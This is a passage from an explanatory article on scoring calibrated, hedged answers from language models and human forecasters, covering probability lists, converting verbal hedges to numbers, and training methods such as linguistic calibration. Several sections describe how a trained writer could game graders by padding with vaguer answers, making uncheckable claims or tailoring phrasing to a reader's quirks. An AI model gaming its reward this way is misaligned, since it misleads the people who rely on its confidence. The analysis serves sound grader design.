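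In tests on the untrained model, removing "None of the above" raised calibration error on these questions from 0.331 to 0.501. Keeping that option but dropping the requirement that probabilities total 1 raised it to 0.435. For the much stronger GPT-4.1, the same changes raised the error from 0.100 to 0.126 and 0.175, respectively. A weaker model seems to need an explicit option for the probability of answers it hasn't listed, which the three-answer model lacked on HotpotQA-Modified.

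When the models were less confident on HotpotQA, they listed more alternatives and gave "None of the above" a higher probability. These patterns became smoother after training. The trained model's lists also contained the gold answer more often at most confidence levels, though training did not reward this.

The format suits some subjects better than others. On olympiad mathematics, asking the untrained Qwen3-4B-Instruct for a distribution reduced its accuracy from 73.4% to 67.0%. Wang and colleagues suggest that a chain of mathematical steps usually leads to one result, so there are few plausible alternatives to list. Training raised accuracy to 74.0%.

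### When several answers are right

The options listed so far have mostly been mutually exclusive, so adding one meant lowering the probability of others. For many questions, though, several answers can be right at once. In Puri and colleagues' example of the doctor, the blood count and the urine test are both appropriate. If someone asks which tests to order, "blood count 0.90, urine test 0.80" can be an honest answer. The total, 1.70, is the number of listed answers the speaker expects to be right.

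The summed reward works here unchanged because it treats each option as a separate yes-or-no question. The two tests have an expected reward of 0.81 + 0.64 = 1.45. A long list can be a complete answer, and six appropriate tests at 0.90 each would have an expected reward of 4.86. A seventh test with a probability of 0.05 would add only 0.0025. A rule that forced the probabilities to total 1 would make the answerer understate each one, and a limit of three answers would prevent a complete list.

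A grader can tell which case applies by checking, for any pair of items, whether both can be right as answers to the question asked and whether either can be right without the other.

| Pair | Can both be right? | Can either be right without the other? | How to score them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appendicitis and a kidney stone, as the one cause of the pain | No | Yes | As rivals, with probabilities that total at most 1 |
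| A blood count and a urine test, as tests to order | Yes | Yes | Separately, with no limit on the total |
| "Complete blood count" and "CBC" | Yes | No | Once, as a single answer |

Whether two items on a list are rivals depends as much on the wording of the question as on the items. Pneumonia and tuberculosis may be rival answers to "Which disease does this patient have?", but they are not rival answers to "Which diseases should the doctor consider?" DDXPlus uses the second kind of question. For one patient who was coughing up blood, the gold list has nine conditions, including pneumonia, tuberculosis and acid reflux. The grader can check these "might be" claims because the dataset lists what a doctor should suspect.

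A confidence of 0.40 in tuberculosis should then mean a 40% chance that tuberculosis belongs on that list, not a 40% chance that the patient has it. The trained model seems to have given the second kind of probability instead of the first. For this patient it gave pulmonary embolism 0.45, pneumonia 0.35 and tuberculosis 0.20. These add up to exactly 1, as if only one of the three could be correct, although both pneumonia and tuberculosis are on the gold list.

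Some pairs of answers don't fit any row of the table. If "pneumonia" is right, "a lung infection" is right too, but "a lung infection" can be right when "pneumonia" is wrong. If the grader accepts both, a model can follow "pneumonia" with "a lung infection", "an infection" and "an illness", and earn almost a full point for each of the vaguest. All those claims may be true and have honest probabilities, so no rule that scores each claim separately will stop this. The grader has to specify how specific an answer must be, or give credit only for the most specific correct one.

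## Getting probabilities out of hedged prose

Most answers to hard questions come as prose, with words like "likely" and "possible" where a scoring rule needs numbers. Suppose a doctor, or a model, writes this about a woman with a fever and pain in the lower right abdomen:

> With this fever and this pattern of pain, appendicitis is likely. A kidney stone is possible, and an ovarian cyst is unlikely. She should have a blood count and a urine test today. If it is her appendix, she should be home within three days of surgery.

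Turning this paragraph into a score takes five steps.

1. Fix a question with a checkable outcome. "What is wrong with her?" is too loose. "Which diagnosis will her hospital record give at discharge?" has an answer that a clerk could look up. Suppose the grader allows five answers: appendicitis, a kidney stone, an ovarian cyst, Crohn's disease and anything else.
2. Find the wording that bears on the question. Here that is the first two sentences. The third recommends tests, and the fourth is a forecast about something else, which applies only if she has appendicitis.
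3. Convert the wording to probabilities. One published table of phrases puts "likely" at 0.75, "possible" at 0.30 and "unlikely" at 0.15. These add up to 1.20, so they still need adjusting.
4. Decide what silence means. The paragraph doesn't mention Crohn's disease or leave room for anything else. Suppose the grader reserves 0.05 for each unmentioned answer and scales the other three to fill the remaining 0.90. Appendicitis then gets 0.5625, a kidney stone 0.225 and a cyst 0.1125.
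5. Apply the scoring rule. If the record gives appendicitis, the log score is −0.575 and the Brier score is −0.260. If it gives Crohn's disease, they are −2.996 and −1.285.

If the writer's real probabilities are those of the running example, from 0.50 for appendicitis down to 0.05 for anything else, the paragraph has an expected log score of −1.363. That is only 0.030 below the −1.333 for stating the numbers outright. The result depends heavily on step 4, because the expected log score would be minus infinity if possibilities the paragraph doesn't mention were given a probability of zero.

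### Readers of intelligence reports

Intelligence analysts rarely put numbers on their forecasts, so researchers who wanted to grade their reports had to convert words into probabilities long before anyone trained a language model. One report on Iran, for example, gave a cleric a "fair chance" of joining the Assembly of Experts. In *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts* (2012), Lehner, Michelson and colleagues had people who hadn't written the reports convert such phrases, because they expected the writers to remember a phrase as a low probability if the event hadn't happened and as a high one if it had.

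The team extracted events from each document in its own words, leaving out conditional forecasts. Several readers wrote down the probability that the document implied for each event, regardless of what they believed, and the team averaged their numbers. Separate raters, who saw neither the documents nor the probabilities, judged whether each event had happened.

The 14 documents came from the publishers Stratfor and Jane's and from the US intelligence community, and contained 237 events. Three people read all the documents. On the 201 events for which all three inferred a probability, their estimates had an intraclass correlation of 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement. When two raters both gave a definite verdict on whether an event had happened, they agreed only 79% of the time. For the forecast that Turkey would eliminate a Kurdish safe haven in northern Iraq, the readers inferred probabilities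 of 0.70, 0.30 and 0.50, and the raters disagreed about whether it had happened.

For the 187 events with a usable outcome, the inferred probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by an average of 0.11, similar to the result in studies where experts gave numbers directly. The average absolute error was much less impressive at 0.356, compared with 0.50 for always answering 0.50. Lehner and colleagues attribute this to the report authors' choice of subjects. Reports on difficult topics leave out the easy calls, and 61% of the forecasts had inferred probabilities between 0.7 and 0.9. When authors choose which events to forecast, their average error depends partly on that choice.

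The readers did most of their work retrospectively, so they might have known the outcomes. For three documents, however, they inferred the probabilities at the start of the forecast period. The average calibration gap was 0.13 for those three and 0.15 for comparable older documents. This gives no sign that hindsight made the results look better, though comparing different documents is only an indirect test.

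Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, did not need readers to infer probabilities from the prose, because analysts in a Canadian government unit had put a number beside each forecast in the internal versions of their reports. The finished versions left the numbers out. Counting each forecast as a single claim, the 1,514 with clear outcomes had an average Brier score of −0.074, compared with −0.25 for always saying 0.50. The forecasts explained 76% of the variation in outcomes. The analysts were somewhat underconfident, with a typical gap of 12.7 percentage points between the probability they gave and how often the events happened.

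About 16% of the unconditional forecasts had no number because they used words such as "could" or "might", which the unit considered too imprecise to convert. To check whether leaving these out mattered, Mandel and Barnes counted them as 0.50, and the average score fell to −0.097. But a forecast of 0.50 scores −0.25 whether or not the event happens, so this check couldn't show whether "could" carried any information. A follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, translated 2,013 verbal forecasts into numbers and again found very good calibration with some underconfidence.

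### Rewarding the writer for the reader's forecast

Lehner and colleagues graded existing reports. Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, turned the same idea into a full training method, the first for long answers. A model writes a paragraph. A reader, human or model, is then asked a question that the paragraph should help to answer, and gives a probability to each possible answer. The writer's reward is the log score of the reader's forecast. The reasoning is that people act on what they take from a text, and a doctor with calibrated probabilities can work out in advance how often acting on them will be a mistake.

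Band and colleagues started with trivia questions whose answers were known and had a language model turn each one into a request for a paragraph on the subject. Because the question was set before the paragraph was written, the writer couldn't choose what to be scored on.

The first training stage, called summary distillation, taught Llama 2 7B to express doubt. For each of 10,000 requests, the researchers sampled eight paragraphs from the model, and Claude 2 merged them into one, with confidence statements that reflected how often each claim appeared. If seven of the eight paragraphs named the same book, the merged paragraph could give that book a high probability. Training on the merged paragraphs taught Llama to write similar ones in one attempt.

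The team then used reinforcement learning on another 40,000 questions. Using Claude as the reader at every step would have been too expensive, so they trained two smaller models to imitate its readings. One lists every answer to the question that the paragraph offers, and the other assigns each listed answer a probability. Unlisted answers get a probability of zero, which is raised to 0.0001 when computing the reward to keep the log score finite. A paragraph that omits the right answer therefore scores about −9.2.

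The second of these models judges each answer separately, so its probabilities need not add up to 1. Without a safeguard, a writer could aim for a paragraph from which the reader concludes that every answer is certain. Band and colleagues subtract a penalty of

λ × |1 − total probability|

If a writer scales up honest probabilities so that they total Z instead of 1, the log score rises by ln Z and the penalty subtracts λ(Z − 1). Since ln Z is never more than Z − 1, scaling up loses points whenever λ is above 1, and the team set λ to 5.

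The table compares three versions of the model, with Claude as the reader for the question sets. The baseline is a "factuality" model trained with a reward for correct answers. Each cell gives accuracy, then calibration error.

| Training | TriviaQA | Science exam questions | Biomedical questions | Biographies, claim by claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality reward | 63.3%, 0.37 | 56.1%, 0.44 | 38.0%, 0.62 | 39.9%, 0.60 |
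| Summary distillation only | 61.0%, 0.17 | 54.9%, 0.31 | 38.5%, 0.39 | 44.5%, 0.30 |
| Distillation, then log-score reward | 64.7%, 0.11 | 56.9%, 0.21 | 38.9%, 0.34 | 46.8%, 0.27 |

The baseline was easy to beat on calibration because the researchers counted it as certain of every answer, since it hardly ever expressed doubt. The last two rows are a better test of the reward, which lowered the calibration error and raised accuracy in all four settings. Band and colleagues attribute some of the higher accuracy on biographies to less precise claims, which are easier to get right.

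Human readers got similar results from the TriviaQA paragraphs, with calibration errors of 0.40 for the baseline, 0.16 after distillation and 0.12 after the full training. So training the writer on an imitation of how a model reads also helped people, at least on trivia.

Some of the trained model's paragraphs list possible answers with probabilities, as in the running example. When asked about the classic book in which a boy hides in a barrel of apples, the model gave *Treasure Island* 75%, *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* 15%, *Tom Sawyer* 5% and "another book" 5%. The last item covers the answers the model didn't name, so the reader doesn't have to decide how much probability to assign them.

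### A confidence for every sentence

A later method replaces the reader's interpretation with a number after each sentence. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LoVEC*, trained models to end every sentence of a long answer with a confidence from 0 to 10. A fact-checking model compares each sentence with supporting evidence and gives it a factuality score on the same scale. With both numbers rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the main part of the reward is the average over sentences of

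f × ln c + (1 − f) × ln(1 − c)

where f is the factuality score and c is the stated confidence. This is the log score for a single claim, extended to claims that are partly right.

The team also tried a version that needs no fact-checker during reinforcement learning. They trained the model on pairs of answers with identical sentences, one with the fact-checker's scores and the other with random numbers, to make the model more likely to produce the first.

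Zhang and colleagues report that their method calibrated Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-It better than earlier methods on three sets of questions with long answers. It was also 20 times faster than methods that estimate confidence by comparing several generated answers. They tested it on answers the model wrote itself and on fixed text to which the model only added numbers. Fixed text makes comparisons fairer, because models that write different sentences are scored on claims of different difficulty.

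When the model does write its own sentences, averaging over them leads to the same padding described in the previous section for lists with probabilities. Zhang and colleagues add smaller rewards for informativeness and format to protect the quality of the text, so they don't rely on the confidence score alone to prevent padding.

Partial credit also makes the number ambiguous. The best confidence to state is then the expected factuality score, so a 7 could mean a 70% chance that the whole sentence is true, or certainty that about 70% of it is. A single number also can't show how the probability is split among the possibilities in a sentence. "The cause is appendicitis, a kidney stone or an ovarian cyst", marked 8, may be well calibrated, but the doctor still doesn't know which of the three to treat.

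### Tables of phrases, readers and numbers

The easiest way to convert hedged wording into probabilities is to use a table of phrases. When Band and colleagues checked biographies, they gave Claude the table used in step 3 above, which comes from a 1990 study by the psychologist Thomas Wallsten. It runs from "almost impossible" at 0.05 to "almost certain" at 0.95, and Claude had to estimate values for phrases that weren't in it.

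A table always converts a given word to the same probability, but people don't all use words as the table does. Lehner and colleagues cite a study in which readings of "likely" ranged from 0.3 to 0.8. In the medical paragraph, those extremes would change the probability of appendicitis after step 4 to 0.36 or 0.58. If appendicitis were the correct diagnosis, the same words would get a log score of −1.02 or −0.55. "Possible" is 0.30 in Wallsten's table, while Mandel and Barnes assumed that readers would take "could" as 0.50.

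A human or model reader can use the context, but different readers reach different numbers.

| Who converted the wording | Text | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Three professional readers | 14 intelligence documents | 0.70 |
| Six professional readers | Two of those documents | 0.62 |
| Pairs of crowdworkers | Paragraphs from Band and colleagues' fully trained model | 0.89 |
| Crowdworkers and Claude 2 | The same kind of paragraphs | 0.63 |

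The first two figures are intraclass correlations, which are lower when one reader's numbers are consistently higher than another's. The others are ordinary correlations, which are unaffected by such a difference, so the rows are only roughly comparable. The 0.89 comes from about 50 paragraphs. The 0.63 may be too high, because the researchers dropped five of their 15 annotators, and removed their labels, after those annotators' agreement with Claude fell sharply. Even so, it is surprisingly low for paragraphs in which many of the confidence statements were plain percentages.

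Explicit numbers remove most of this disagreement and keep distinctions that words lose. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues rounded 888,328 numerical forecasts of world events to match common verbal expressions, including those recommended to intelligence analysts. This consistently made the forecasts less accurate.

Disagreement about what a phrase means can worsen a score far more than rounding does. If a writer who believes 0.85 writes "likely" and the reader takes it as 0.75, the expected Brier score for that claim worsens by 0.01. If the writer means 0.75 and the reader takes it as 0.30, it worsens by 0.20.

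### Scoring one text against another

The grader often has a reference text instead of a one-word answer. For example, an instructor may have written a review of a student's essay and want to score other students' reviews against it. Yifan Wu and Jason Hartline proposed a method called ElicitationGPT in 2024. A language model breaks the reference text into points, then checks whether the student's review agrees with each point, disagrees with it or doesn't mention it. The method treats agreement or disagreement as a confident report. If the review doesn't mention a point, the method uses the prior probability, which is how often that point holds across such texts. A proper scoring rule then scores the reports.

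This is a sensible answer to step 4, because a student who knows nothing about a point does best to leave it out. Suppose the essay's argument is sound in 70% of cases and the grader uses the Brier score. A student who praises the argument without reading it has an expected score of −0.30, while one who doesn't mention it has −0.21. But the student can only criticise the argument, leave it out or praise it, which count as probabilities of 0, 0.70 and 1. The best choice is the one closest to the student's belief, so a student who is more than 85% sure the argument is sound should praise it, and one who is less than 35% sure should criticise it. The grader can't distinguish a belief of 0.40 from one of 0.80, because both lead to silence, and a "probably" in the review has to become either a firm claim or silence.

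Many proper rules would work for the last step, but some give scores that people find odd. *Aligned Textual Scoring Rules*, a 2025 paper by Lu, Wu, Hartline and Curry, searches among proper rules for the one whose scores come closest to human scores. The resulting rule matched human preferences better than earlier ones.

In August 2026, Xu, Lu and colleagues tested how easily writers could manipulate text evaluation metrics, using seven datasets of peer reviews, summaries and answers to questions (*Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics*). One of their six manipulations rewrites claims as hedges, so that "the method is effective" becomes "the method may have some merit". A metric passes if this rewriting doesn't significantly raise the average score it gives.

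Across the tests, language models acting as judges agreed best with human ratings but were vulnerable to manipulation. Metrics based on mutual information, a measure of how much one text reveals about another, were much harder to manipulate. These results concern manipulation in general and don't establish that hedging in particular raised the judges' scores. The same team designed the tests and the metric that did best.

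The hedging test is harder to interpret than the others because hedging is sometimes an improvement. If reviewers state claims with 90% confidence and are right half the time, softening the claims should raise their scores under any proper rule, so a metric that fails the test on such reviews might be working correctly.

Mutual information resists manipulation because rewriting a text without new knowledge of the reference can't increase the information the text contains about it. If every "is effective" became "may have some merit" and every "is ineffective" became "may have some flaws", a reader could undo the change, so the exact mutual information would stay the same. If both became "may have some merit", the mutual information would fall. For the same reason, mutual information doesn't measure calibration. A reviewer who always writes "90%" where "60%" would be accurate gives just as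 much information to a reader who knows the habit, but misleads one who takes the 90% literally. Mutual information therefore rewards resolution, as defined in the decomposition of the Brier score.

### Honest to whom?

When a reader stands between the text and the score, the writer's expected reward is

Σ pᵢ × S(f(z), i)

where z is the text, f(z) is the reader's forecast after reading it, and p is what the writer believes. A strictly proper rule makes this highest when f(z) = p. The writer therefore does best with whatever text leads this reader to p, and the words themselves need not be accurate.

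Suppose the writer thinks appendicitis has a probability of 0.75, and the grader's reader takes "likely" as 0.60 and "almost certain" as 0.80. Compared with stating 0.75, writing "almost certain" adds 0.0025 to the expected Brier score, and writing "likely" adds 0.0225. Training would push the writer towards "almost certain", which gives the grader's reader nearly the right probability but would mislead a patient who takes it as 0.95. Percentages are safest for the writer because different readers are most likely to interpret them the same way. Band and colleagues note that many of their model's confidence statements were fairly unambiguous for this reason, and that agreement between people and models on vaguer phrases remains to be studied.

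Readers who know something about the subject also distort the writer's incentive. Suppose a reader averages the text's probability with their own. If the reader already gives appendicitis 0.80 and the writer believes 0.50, the writer must state 0.20 to bring the reader to 0.50. A reader who ignores the text gives every text the same score, so training on that reward would teach the writer nothing.

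Band and colleagues told their readers to ignore what they already knew, but it is doubtful that people can. In *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market*, Stastny and Lehner (2018) asked five experienced analysts for their own probabilities on questions drawn from 41 intelligence reports. The analysts then read each report and inferred the probability it implied. They were told to consider only what was written. Their inferred probabilities differed by 0.5 or more on 22 of the 83 questions that at least two of them answered.

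Stastny and Lehner compared each analyst's personal and inferred probabilities with the average inferred probability for the question. If personal views had no influence, the two should have fallen on the same side of that average about half the time. They did so 61% of the time, which the researchers considered a small effect. Mandel (2019) disagreed in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate*. He found a correlation of 0.52 between the analysts' personal and inferred probabilities, and a correlation of 0.98 between the accuracy of the two across the five analysts.

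Mandel's figures probably overstate the problem. Analysts and report authors follow the same events, so their probabilities would be correlated even if every analyst read perfectly. Each analyst also answered a different mix of questions, and a hard set would lower both of that person's scores. These objections apply less to the 61% result, which compares people who read the same report and still shows some influence. A small but consistent bias matters more in training than in a one-off evaluation because the writer has thousands of chances to adapt to it.

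Lehner and colleagues recommend including some readers who know nothing about the subject. If the reader is a model, a designer could also swap the names of two diagnoses in the text and check that their probabilities swap too. If appendicitis keeps its high probability after the swap, the model isn't relying on the text.

### Bare lists and uncheckable claims

A knowledgeable reader can also undo scoring rules' advantage over mention-counting. Suppose the writer lists only "appendicitis, a kidney stone or an ovarian cyst", with no hedges. The table shows the expected log score if the writer holds the beliefs in the running example.

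| Text | How the reader converts it | Expected log score |
|---|---|---|
| Bare list | 0.30 for each name, 0.05 for each unmentioned answer | −1.473 |
| Hedged paragraph | Table of phrases, 0.05 for each unmentioned answer | −1.363 |
| Explicit probabilities | Copies them | −1.333 |
| Bare list | Fills in the right probabilities from medical knowledge | −1.333 |

With the literal reader, adding hedges raises the writer's score, and adding numbers raises it a little more. A bare list scores as well as the full set of probabilities with the expert reader, because the writer gets credit for knowledge that only the reader had. The writer therefore has no reason to supply the probabilities.

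A reader with no outside knowledge still has to choose among the three readings of a list described earlier. Band and colleagues' trained model wrote that it was uncertain whether Rory Byrne, a racing car designer, was born in Ireland or Scotland. If this means that he was born in one of the two, a reader might give each 0.50 and every other country zero. If it only means that both are possible, other countries should keep some probability. Byrne was born in South Africa, so the log score falls to its minimum if the reader gave other countries zero, and is low but above the minimum if they kept some probability. For models that expressed no confidence, Band and colleagues used the first answer the model named and treated it as certain. A rule like this discourages bare lists if the designer fixes it before training and applies it to every text.

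Many claims in ordinary prose are excluded before scoring. Mandel and Barnes started with 3,881 judgements from intelligence reports. A quarter were explanations of past or current events, and 15% were conditional forecasts. Others had no number or no clear outcome, and after a few further exclusions only 39% remained.

A grader can score a vague forecast by writing a precise question about it. In a hypothetical example from Stastny and Lehner, a warning of "widespread fighting" becomes a question about whether a confrontation will kill at least 100 people within a week. The outcome is then easy to check, but the forecaster may have given widespread fighting a probability of 60% and such a confrontation only 20%. This mismatch was apparently not the main source of error in their study, where the average absolute error was 0.412 for the precise questions and 0.427 for questions that kept the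 report's vague wording.

If the grader takes the questions from the finished text, the writer can benefit from making claims that nobody can check. Under the log score, a claim scores zero at best, and an uncheckable claim also gets zero, so "Her digestion is out of balance" would score as well as a perfect diagnosis. Fixing the question before the text is written, as Band and colleagues did, removes this advantage, because the vague sentence is then scored as if the writer had said nothing about the discharge diagnosis.

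The protection covers only the questions that the grader asks. Band and colleagues scored each training paragraph only on the question in the request, so overconfidence elsewhere in the paragraph went unpunished. The trained model divided its probabilities among the possible books with apple barrels, then wrote that it was certain the tale had "become beloved by generations of readers". A grader could draw several questions that the writer can't predict. For the woman with abdominal pain, these might include whether she has surgery and, if the surgeon removes her appendix, whether she is home within three days. The writer would then have a reason to give an honest probability for her return home too.
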